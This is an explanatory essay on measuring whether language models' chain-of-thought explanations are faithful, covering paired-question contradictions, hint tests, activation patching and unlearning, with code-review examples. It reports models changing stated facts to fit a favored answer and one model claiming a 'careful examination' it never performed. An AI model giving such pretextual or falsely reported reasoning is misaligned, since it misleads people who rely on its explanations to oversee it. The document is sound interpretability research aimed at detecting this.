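The expected answer for a non-equivalent program, "no", is sometimes wrong. Changing `>= 0` to `> 0` in the Java function adds a fault but doesn't supply the missing check. If a model explains how to add the check to the altered program, its explanation also applies to the original, so the test counts a correct "yes" as a contradiction. The same would happen in `largest` if the tester changed `>` to `<` but left `best = 0` in place.

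MetaReJ measures soundness, since the annotators judged whether each explanation was right about the bug. It may give the wrong signal about faithfulness. Nguyen Tung and colleagues found that it most often missed incorrect explanations when the model was "stubborn" and consistently justified its mistake. But if a model misreads a loop the same way every time and reports that misreading, its explanation is faithful. MetaReJ also shows the model its own patch before asking for new explanations, so the answers may agree because they all justify that patch.

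### The same answer to opposite questions

An explanation also implies an answer to the opposite question. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", putting each question separately. The pairs covered places, films, books and other subjects, and the researchers filtered them so that the right answer was "yes" to one question and "no" to the other. Each model answered each question ten times, writing a chain of thought each time.

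The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. The model also had to lean toward "yes" or "no" by at least 5 points across all questions of the same type, and that lean had to favor the wrong answer on the question it did worse on.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, almost always denied that the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. In one response it reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, which implies that the salt flat is south of the river. But the model denied this too in 126 of 200 responses, in one case on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

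The table gives the share of the 4,834 pairs that met the conditions.

| Model | Rate | Model | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% | DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% | ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% | GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, before instruction training | 3.25% | DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
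| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, long thinking | 0.25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no thinking | 1.84% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, short thinking | 0.04% |

The lowest rates are hard to interpret. One of the researchers checked a sample by hand and estimated that about 2% of the pairs were still ambiguous, which is higher than the rate for nine of the 16 entries. Ambiguity can't explain GPT-4o-mini's 13.49%. Forcing a choice between "yes" and "no" also raised the rate for some models. When the researchers allowed "N/A" as an answer, the rate fell from 2.17% to 1.03% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only to 12.81% for GPT-4o-mini.

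These contradictions are stronger evidence than a changed verdict, because when a verdict flips after a renaming, both explanations can still be faithful. In many of the contradictory pairs, the model gave the same verdict twice but stated different facts to support it. A model would give a film one release date when asked whether it came out later than another film, and a different date when asked the reverse, so that "no" seemed right both times. The mistakes favoured the answer that the model already leaned toward, which suggests that the answer influenced the stated facts. If the model had just been unsure of the dates, it would have made mistakes equally often whichever film came first in the question.

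Arcuschin and colleagues point out that the wording of a question may also affect which facts the model recalls, and those facts may then determine the answer. The explanation would then be faithful to biased recall. This can't account for pairs where the model kept the same facts but switched to a different argument, as it may have done with the river and the salt flat. Such pairs made up a median of 18% of the unfaithful pairs in the eight models with enough cases to compare. In a further 52%, only the facts changed, so biased recall could still explain about half of the evidence.

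The study didn't include code, but its method could be even more informative for code. A tester could ask "Does `largest` return the largest element of every non-empty list?" and, separately, "Is there a non-empty list for which `largest` returns something else?" Suppose the model answers "no" to both, saying first that `best` starts at 0 and then that it starts at the first element. The line that initializes `best` is in both prompts, so the model doesn't have to recall it. It could still have misread the line once, but if its claims about the code keep changing to support the answer it tends to give, over many runs and programs, misreading is an unlikely explanation.

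Arcuschin's group also looked for false claims about the work behind an answer. On a competition problem about an equation with exponent *n*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried one example for *n* = 2, which failed. It then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out every *n* of 2 or more. The answer was right, but the chain of thought contained no such examination. In a separate conversation, the same model identified the step as invalid. A model reviewing code would make the same kind of false claim if it said it had checked every branch after tracing only one. A tester could compare that claim with the written trace.

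### When an explanation leaves out a hint

Researchers disagree about whether an explanation that omits an influential factor is unfaithful or, as Zaman and Srivastava argue, perhaps only incomplete. A language model's computation is spread over many parts that work at the same time, and a short text can't describe all of it. In the published version of their paper, Zaman and Srivastava limit their claim to saying that a missing hint isn't enough to prove a chain of thought unfaithful. They don't claim that all chains of thought are faithful.

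Their evidence includes the repeated attempts and the separation of direct from indirect effects. They also applied two other tests, one of them the filler test, to chains of thought that did not mention a hint. With the professor hint, the filler test classified roughly 20% to 40% of these chains as faithful for Llama 3.2 3B, and usually under 20% for the other two models.

The other test retrains the model to make one reasoning step less probable, then checks whether the model's answer changes when it responds without a chain of thought. A chain counts as faithful if the answer changes for any of its steps. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the chains passed. But requiring only one step makes the test easy to pass, because retraining can also change an answer by accident. On one set of science questions, retraining changed 7.5% of Gemma 3 4B's answers to other questions. At that rate,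 a chain with five steps would pass by accident about 32% of the time, and 33.6% of Gemma's chains passed. Llama's result is more convincing, because 65.1% of its chains passed and the same calculation predicts only 11% by accident.

Even so, these tests can show that the reasoning mattered, but not that it reports why the model switched to the hinted answer. A hint may lead a model to generate arguments for one option, and those arguments may then lead it to choose that option. The chain of thought would then be a cause of the answer but still a misleading account of it. How a hint affects the answer also depends on its type. Most of the effect passed through the chain of thought when black squares marked the suggested answer, but most of it was direct when metadata in the prompt stated the answer. Zaman and Srivastava associate this direct effect with post-hoc rationalization.

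In a 2024 forum post, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, the blogger nostalgebraist argued more broadly that people's decisions also depend on many factors, including some they are unaware of, and that nobody expects their explanations to list them all. Nostalgebraist also objected to planted errors, comparing them to a machine that takes control of your voice, makes you say that everyone in France speaks Italian, and releases you just before you name the main language of Paris. If you then say "French", the experimenter will call you unfaithful. Nostalgebraist accepted that models may hide their reasons if training gives them an incentive to.

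The comparison with people is fair for most of what an explanation leaves out. A model that rejects `largest` doesn't need to mention that it knows Python. But in the cases that a hint test counts, the hint changed the verdict, except where the verdict switched by chance. A doctor who accurately describes a drug's benefits but doesn't mention being paid by its manufacturer has also given an incomplete explanation, and may have left out what the patient most needs to know.

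The explanation's predictions can help settle individual cases. Suppose the prompt attributes `largest` to a beginner, and the model answers "incorrect" and cites `best = 0` as the reason. Taken at face value, this explanation implies that the verdict would be the same without the attribution. If the tester removes the attribution and the model still answers "incorrect" in repeated runs, leaving it out of the explanation was harmless. If the model usually answers "correct", the explanation is worse than incomplete, because it would mislead anyone who used it to predict the model's verdicts.

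The explanation might still describe the reasoning accurately. The beginner's name could have made the model check the code more carefully, find the fault, and reject the function for the reason it gave. But a model that rejected the function because of the name alone, and cited the fault as a pretext, could produce the same pair of verdicts with and without the name.

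## Tracing the explanation's effect inside the model

A model can give the same verdicts whether its explanation states the reason it used or a pretext, but the content of the stated reason affects the verdict only in the first case. A tester who can change the model's internal values can check for this effect directly.

### Patching a stated step

Activation patching is easiest to follow with an execution trace. Suppose a model traces `largest([3, 7, 5])`, writes that `best` becomes 7 after the second element, and predicts an output of 7. The tester then takes three steps:

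1. Run the model on `largest([3, 9, 5])`, where it writes that `best` becomes 9, and save one layer's internal values at the position of that 9.
2. Repeat the first run up to the position where the model wrote 7.
3. Replace the same layer's values there with the saved ones, and let the model finish its trace and answer.

The text still contains a 7, but the later layers at that position now use values that belong to a 9. If the model answers 9, the patched number has affected the answer. If it answers 7, the patch had no visible effect. If it answers 4, the patch has probably just disrupted the computation.

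The flip-to-target rule counts a step as used only when the model gives the specific answer that the altered step implies. Other patching studies use a looser measure. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026), for example, replaces the internal values at the positions of a chain of thought with values from a run without one, and measures how much the answer's log-probability drops. It compares this drop with the drop from patching the same number of random positions elsewhere. A larger drop for the chain-of-thought positions shows that the model needs something there, but that may not be what the text there states.

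The rule works better for predicted outputs or faulty lines than for yes-or-no verdicts, where any change gives the target.

### How often the stated content reaches the answer

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, applied the rule to lookup puzzles. They gave two small Qwen models lists of facts of the form "The r of X is Y" and asked questions that required two to six lookups in a row. The facts used made-up names, so the models couldn't know the answers from training. The models had to write the result of each lookup as a numbered step.

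For each step, the researchers changed one fact so that the step would produce a different name. They made sure the original list contained the facts needed to continue from that name, so every patch implied one particular final answer. They used only runs in which the model had answered correctly in the required format, 224 of 250 for Qwen3-4B.

| What the researchers did to Qwen3-4B | Answer changed to the target |
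|---|---|
| Edited the name in the written step | 88.2% |
| Patched the step at layer 8 | 76.9% |
| Patched the underlying fact in the prompt | 83% |
| Patched a random position outside the steps | 11.3% |
| Patched after the model had answered | 0% |

The model answered with a name patched in from an unrelated puzzle in only 1% to 15% of cases, so patching doesn't simply insert a word for the model to repeat. The effect of patching a step disappeared by layer 20 of 36, which suggests that the model draws on the step through its early and middle layers when it generates the later text.

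About three quarters of the steps passed their content on to the answer, which is good evidence that the model used them. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also conclude that text editing overstates faithfulness by 11.4 percentage points, but this is much less secure because patching can miss real dependence. The answer to a puzzle depends on the facts in the prompt, yet patching those facts produced the target only 83% of the time. They treat 83% as a ceiling and put the steps at about 96% of it, although 76.9 divided by 83 is about 93%. If patching misses as much at the steps as at the facts, the model was using about 93% of its steps, which is more than text editing found. This comparison is rough because the model has to write all its steps again after a fact is patched.

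The two methods also differ in which name the model can use. A text edit replaces the old name, so the model can use the new one in everything it writes afterwards. A patch at layer 8 leaves the old name in the text and in the first layers, so the model may still use it. If the two names have different lengths, the patch transfers only part of the new one. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane suggest that after a text edit the model may simply be rereading its altered transcript, but rereading is also how a model would use a written step in an ordinary run.

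The gap between the methods was 20.2 points for puzzles with two lookups and 6.6 points for those with six. The researchers warn that text editing overstates faithfulness most on easy problems. But the patching rate stayed between 75% and 79% throughout, so text edits must have worked at least 95% of the time on the shortest puzzles. The large gap there could mean patching failed on about a fifth of the steps the model was using.

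The smaller Qwen3-1.7B reached only 54.8% with patching, and its rate fell from 68.4% with two lookups to 29.7% with six. The researchers conclude that a weaker model's stated reasoning turns into narration as tasks get harder. The text-editing rate was 9 to 19 points higher, so it must have fallen steeply too. Mistakes after the patch could also explain some of the decline. Suppose a model uses every step but gets each lookup right 80% of the time. After a patch to the first of six steps, it must get five more lookups right to reach the target, which happens in about 33% of cases. The rule scores the other cases as if the model had ignored the patched step.

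### Following a cue through code

Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, patched four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters while the models predicted the outputs of short Python functions. In some versions, a name or comment contradicted the code, such as "odd" on a function that tests for even numbers. These conflicts lowered accuracy by about 40 points on average, though the researchers had selected functions that misled at least one of the models.

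The researchers scored each patch by how far it moved the model's preference from one output toward the other, where 1 is the full distance. Patching the changed word had its greatest effect around layer 2, with a median score of 1.01. A few later positions in the program mattered most around layers 10 and 11, with a median of 0.52, and the final position mattered most around layers 23 to 26, with a median of 1.00. The 0.52 median is partly a result of the method, because the researchers counted only positions that scored at least 0.3. The order of the layers still shows roughly how a misleading word affects the answer.

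The models gave their outputs without explaining them. But when they wrote unit tests instead, part of the effect passed through the part of the test they had already written before the expected value. So patching can trace information about a program through text the model itself wrote, as testing an explanation requires.

### Values that control a verdict on code

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, looked for the internal values that control a yes-or-no verdict. They had Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b write solutions to programming problems and then judge their own solutions with a single word. The verdicts were not very accurate, with an average accuracy on correct and faulty programs between 57% and 74%.

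The researchers compare their method to debugging. A programmer pauses a program on two different inputs, copies a variable from the second run into the first, and checks whether the first run now gives the second one's result. A language model has no named variable for "this program is correct", so the researchers trained a search to find six directions in the model's internal values that play this role. Let *h*<sub>base</sub> be the values at the last position of the prompt for one program, and *h*<sub>source</sub> the values for another. The patched values are

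```
h_new = h_base + R Rᵀ (h_source − h_base)
```

The columns of *R* are the six directions. Multiplying by *R Rᵀ* keeps only the part of the difference that lies along them, so everything else about the first program stays the same. A swap succeeds if the first program gets the second program's verdict. On new pairs of programs, about 95% of swaps succeeded in layers 39 to 43 of Qwen3-Coder, and 91% to 95% in layers 17 to 21 of gpt-oss. These rates include pairs with the same verdict, where the swap only has to leave the verdict unchanged.

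Campos and colleagues then used the six directions to predict which verdicts were right. The table gives the AUROC, which here is the chance that a right verdict scores higher than a wrong one. The last two columns give results for predictors trained on one benchmark and tested on the other. LiveCodeBench (LCB) contains contest problems, and BigCodeBench (BCB) contains practical tasks that use software libraries.

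| Predictor | Same language | New language | LCB to BCB | BCB to LCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder: confidence in the verdict | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.552 | 0.669 |
| Qwen3-Coder: all values in a layer | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.480 | 0.516 |
| Qwen3-Coder: six directions | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.485 | 0.695 |
| gpt-oss: confidence in the verdict | 0.542 | 0.536 | 0.598 | 0.544 |
| gpt-oss: all values in a layer | 0.774 | 0.668 | 0.478 | 0.476 |
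| gpt-oss: six directions | 0.713 | 0.646 | 0.599 | 0.605 |

The directions clearly helped with Qwen3-Coder when the programming language changed, but they didn't help reliably with gpt-oss or across benchmarks. A predictor trained on Qwen3-Coder's contest problems did slightly worse than guessing on the practical tasks.

These scores measure how well the directions identify right verdicts, not how well they control the verdicts. In the gpt-oss layers where nearly every swap succeeded, once the language changed, the directions predicted right verdicts no better than random directions did.

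Neither result shows whether an explanation is faithful, because the models didn't write any. The researchers made gpt-oss, a reasoning model, skip its usual reasoning. A model that rejects `largest` because of a beginner's name will also have internal values that control its "No" just before it answers. Finding those values doesn't show whether the name, the code or a sentence about `best = 0` produced them.

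### Joining the explanation to the verdict

An experiment could combine the two approaches. The tester has a model write a chain of thought and a verdict for the faulty `largest`, then for the version with `best = xs[0]`. In the first chain, the model writes that `best` starts at 0, and in the second, that it starts at the first element. The tester uses runs like these to find the directions that control the verdict, since directions found in runs without reasoning may not apply, and then patches the sentence from the second run into the first. If the sentence affects the verdict, the values along those directions should move toward "correct", though perhaps not far enough to change the verdict.

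The tester should also patch the line of code itself while keeping the sentence's values as they were. This can separate three kinds of model:

| Patched from the repaired version | Verdict depends on the sentence | Verdict depends directly on the code | Either one is enough for "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the sentence | correct | incorrect | incorrect |
| Only the line of code | incorrect | correct | incorrect |
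| Both | correct | correct | correct |

The two sentences need the same number of tokens (words or parts of words) so that the token positions match. Abdelsalam and colleagues built their pairs of programs this way.

The internal values at a sentence can contain more than the sentence states, which is a harder problem. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, copied values from chains of thought about school mathematics into runs where the model answered directly. The patched runs were more accurate than the original chains, so some of the values must have contained a right answer that the written reasoning failed to reach. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, found that models often settle on an answer before they start writing. The values at the sentence about `best`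 may therefore already contain the verdict, and patching them could flip the new verdict without transferring the reason.

To check for this, the tester can take the second sentence from a program that is incorrect for a different reason. Suppose that program starts from `xs[0]` and loops over `xs[:-1]`, and the model has to name the faulty line along with its verdict. If the patch makes the model name the loop instead of `best = 0`, the patch has transferred the reason. If the patch transfers only the verdict, the model should still name `best = 0`.

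Finding the same information in the explanation and the verdict isn't enough to show that the explanation affected the verdict. Wang and colleagues compared the internal features active when a model answered directly with those active when it answered after a chain of thought. When the overlap was above the median, removing the shared features had an above-median effect on the answer 54% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance.

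The name the beginner chose, `largest`, needs a separate test. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) keep a model's response fixed, add a suggestion to the prompt, and trace how it changes the next-word probabilities at each point in the response. This method could show where `largest` makes a difference in the reasoning chain. If the name makes the model more likely to write about `best = 0`, and patching shows that this sentence affects the verdict, the name probably influenced the verdict through the stated reason.

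### Unlearning a reasoning step

Another approach changes the model's weights. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) introduced the retraining test that Zaman and Srivastava applied to hints, in *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*. They argue that deleting a statement from the text doesn't remove the knowledge behind it, because the model can retrieve that knowledge from its weights. Their retraining targets only the important words of a step and keeps the model's predictions for unrelated steps about the same. As in the hint study, the model then answers without a chain of thought, and if one answer changes, the whole chain counts as faithful.

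Tutek's group tested four models with up to 8 billion parameters on five sets of multiple-choice questions. Unlearning changed the answer for 22% to 86% of the chains of thought, depending on the model and question set. Inserting a mistake into the text changed it for 16% to 66%, and did so less often than unlearning in 15 of the 20 combinations. The group suggests that text edits may underestimate faithfulness, the opposite of Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's conclusion. The tasks help explain the difference. Tutek's group used only questions that the model answered the same way with and without a chain of thought, so it could often reach the same answer despite a mistake in the text. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's lookup puzzles made the model more likely to depend on its written steps.

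An unchanged answer is ambiguous here too. Tutek and colleagues point out that the unlearning may have failed, or the model may have had another line of reasoning. They treat their rate as a lower bound on faithfulness, but it is one only if the answers changed because the model lost the knowledge in the step, not because of side effects of the retraining.

To check for side effects, they asked each retrained model 20 other questions from the same set. Between 94.8% and 99.5% of the answers stayed the same. With about five steps per chain, the chance that at least one retraining changes a given unrelated answer is between 2% and 23%. The worst case was Mistral on sports questions, where unlearning changed the answer for 45% of the chains. Side effects could explain about half of that result, but much less of most others.

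Even this may underestimate the problem, because the retraining uses the text of the question itself and so could disturb the answer to that question more than answers to others. Some steps also state the answer, and making those words less probable could change the answer whether or not the model had used the reasoning. A better control would unlearn a sentence on the same topic that the model didn't write and that doesn't mention the answer. Only the extra changes from unlearning the model's own steps would then count as evidence of faithfulness.

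Two of the study's supporting results are weaker than they look. The researchers report a correlation of 0.889 between how thoroughly they unlearned the steps and how often the answer changed. Across the 20 combinations in their main results, the correlation is only about 0.07, so the higher figure probably comes from comparing different strengths of retraining. Stronger retraining would change more answers even if it only damaged the model. The researchers also found that retrained models usually wrote reasoning for a different answer, but checked this only when the answer given after reasoning had already changed.

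Unlearning suits facts a model has memorized, and the researchers chose factual questions partly because facts are easier to unlearn than arithmetic. Unlearning is a poor fit for most explanations of code. The model doesn't need to remember that `best` starts at 0, because the line is in the prompt. The method could work better for a security verdict that depends on knowing that a library function is unsafe.

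### Routes the model doesn't normally use

A patch can change an answer through a route that doesn't affect it in ordinary runs. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) demonstrates this with a network of three internal units. The first and third units copy the input, and the second is always 0. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the first unit has no connection to it. An input of 1 gives units (1, 0, 1) and an output of 1, and an input of 5 gives units (5, 0, 5) and an output of 5.

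We can apply the formula from Campos and colleagues with a single direction that mixes the first two units equally. Patching from the second input into the first then gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch changes the output by activating the second unit, which is always 0 in ordinary runs, even though it seems to have found where the network stores its input. Replacing the first two units completely would give (5, 0, 1) and leave the output at 1.

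The same thing can happen in a language model. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), one misleading direction reduced a model's preference for the right answer by 46.7%, while patching the entire component that contained it had only a small effect (−8% on the same scale). A tester can therefore compare the two kinds of patch to look for misleading directions. A mismatch doesn't prove that a direction is misleading, though, because a direction that the original researchers had validated also had a larger effect than a complete patch. Others have replied that effects through dormant routes can still be meaningful. Such effects may show what a model *could* do with information, but faithfulness depends on what it did in the run that the explanation describes.

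This illusion could affect the results of Campos and colleagues, who searched for directions that would change the verdict. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane avoided it by copying all of a layer's values at a step. But their patches put the values for one name into a text that contains another, a combination that wouldn't arise in an ordinary run. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many kinds of intervention push a model's values outside their natural range, which is sometimes harmless but can activate hidden routes. Experiments by Kang and colleagues with layer patching and frozen attention suggest that the opposite error is also possible, because an intervention can make a model stop using a step.

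### Small models and closed models

The language models in these patching and unlearning studies have at most about 30 billion parameters, and most have 8 billion or fewer, so the results may not apply to the leading models. Chen, Plaat and van Stein, in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, copied features of a chain of thought into runs without one. This made the right answers more probable in a model with 2.8 billion parameters but had no reliable effect in one with 70 million. In the lookup puzzles, the larger Qwen model also used more of its steps than the smaller one. But the largest model in Somov and colleagues' experiments followed its edited traces much less often than some smaller models did, so faithfulness may not rise with size.

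Researchers can patch larger open models if they have enough computing time. Patching and unlearning require access to a model's internal values or weights, so outsiders can't run these tests on a closed model unless its developer gives them access. Without that access, they have to rely on editing text and testing predictions.

Open models could at least help calibrate those tests. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's figures imply that text editing produced the target answer for about 751 of 851 steps in Qwen3-4B, and that patching also did so for about 640 of those 751, or 85%. Of the 100 steps where text editing failed, patching succeeded for 14. Similar figures for explanations of code would help an outsider interpret the result of a text edit on a closed model, but only if the closed model responds to edits and patches the same way the open one does.
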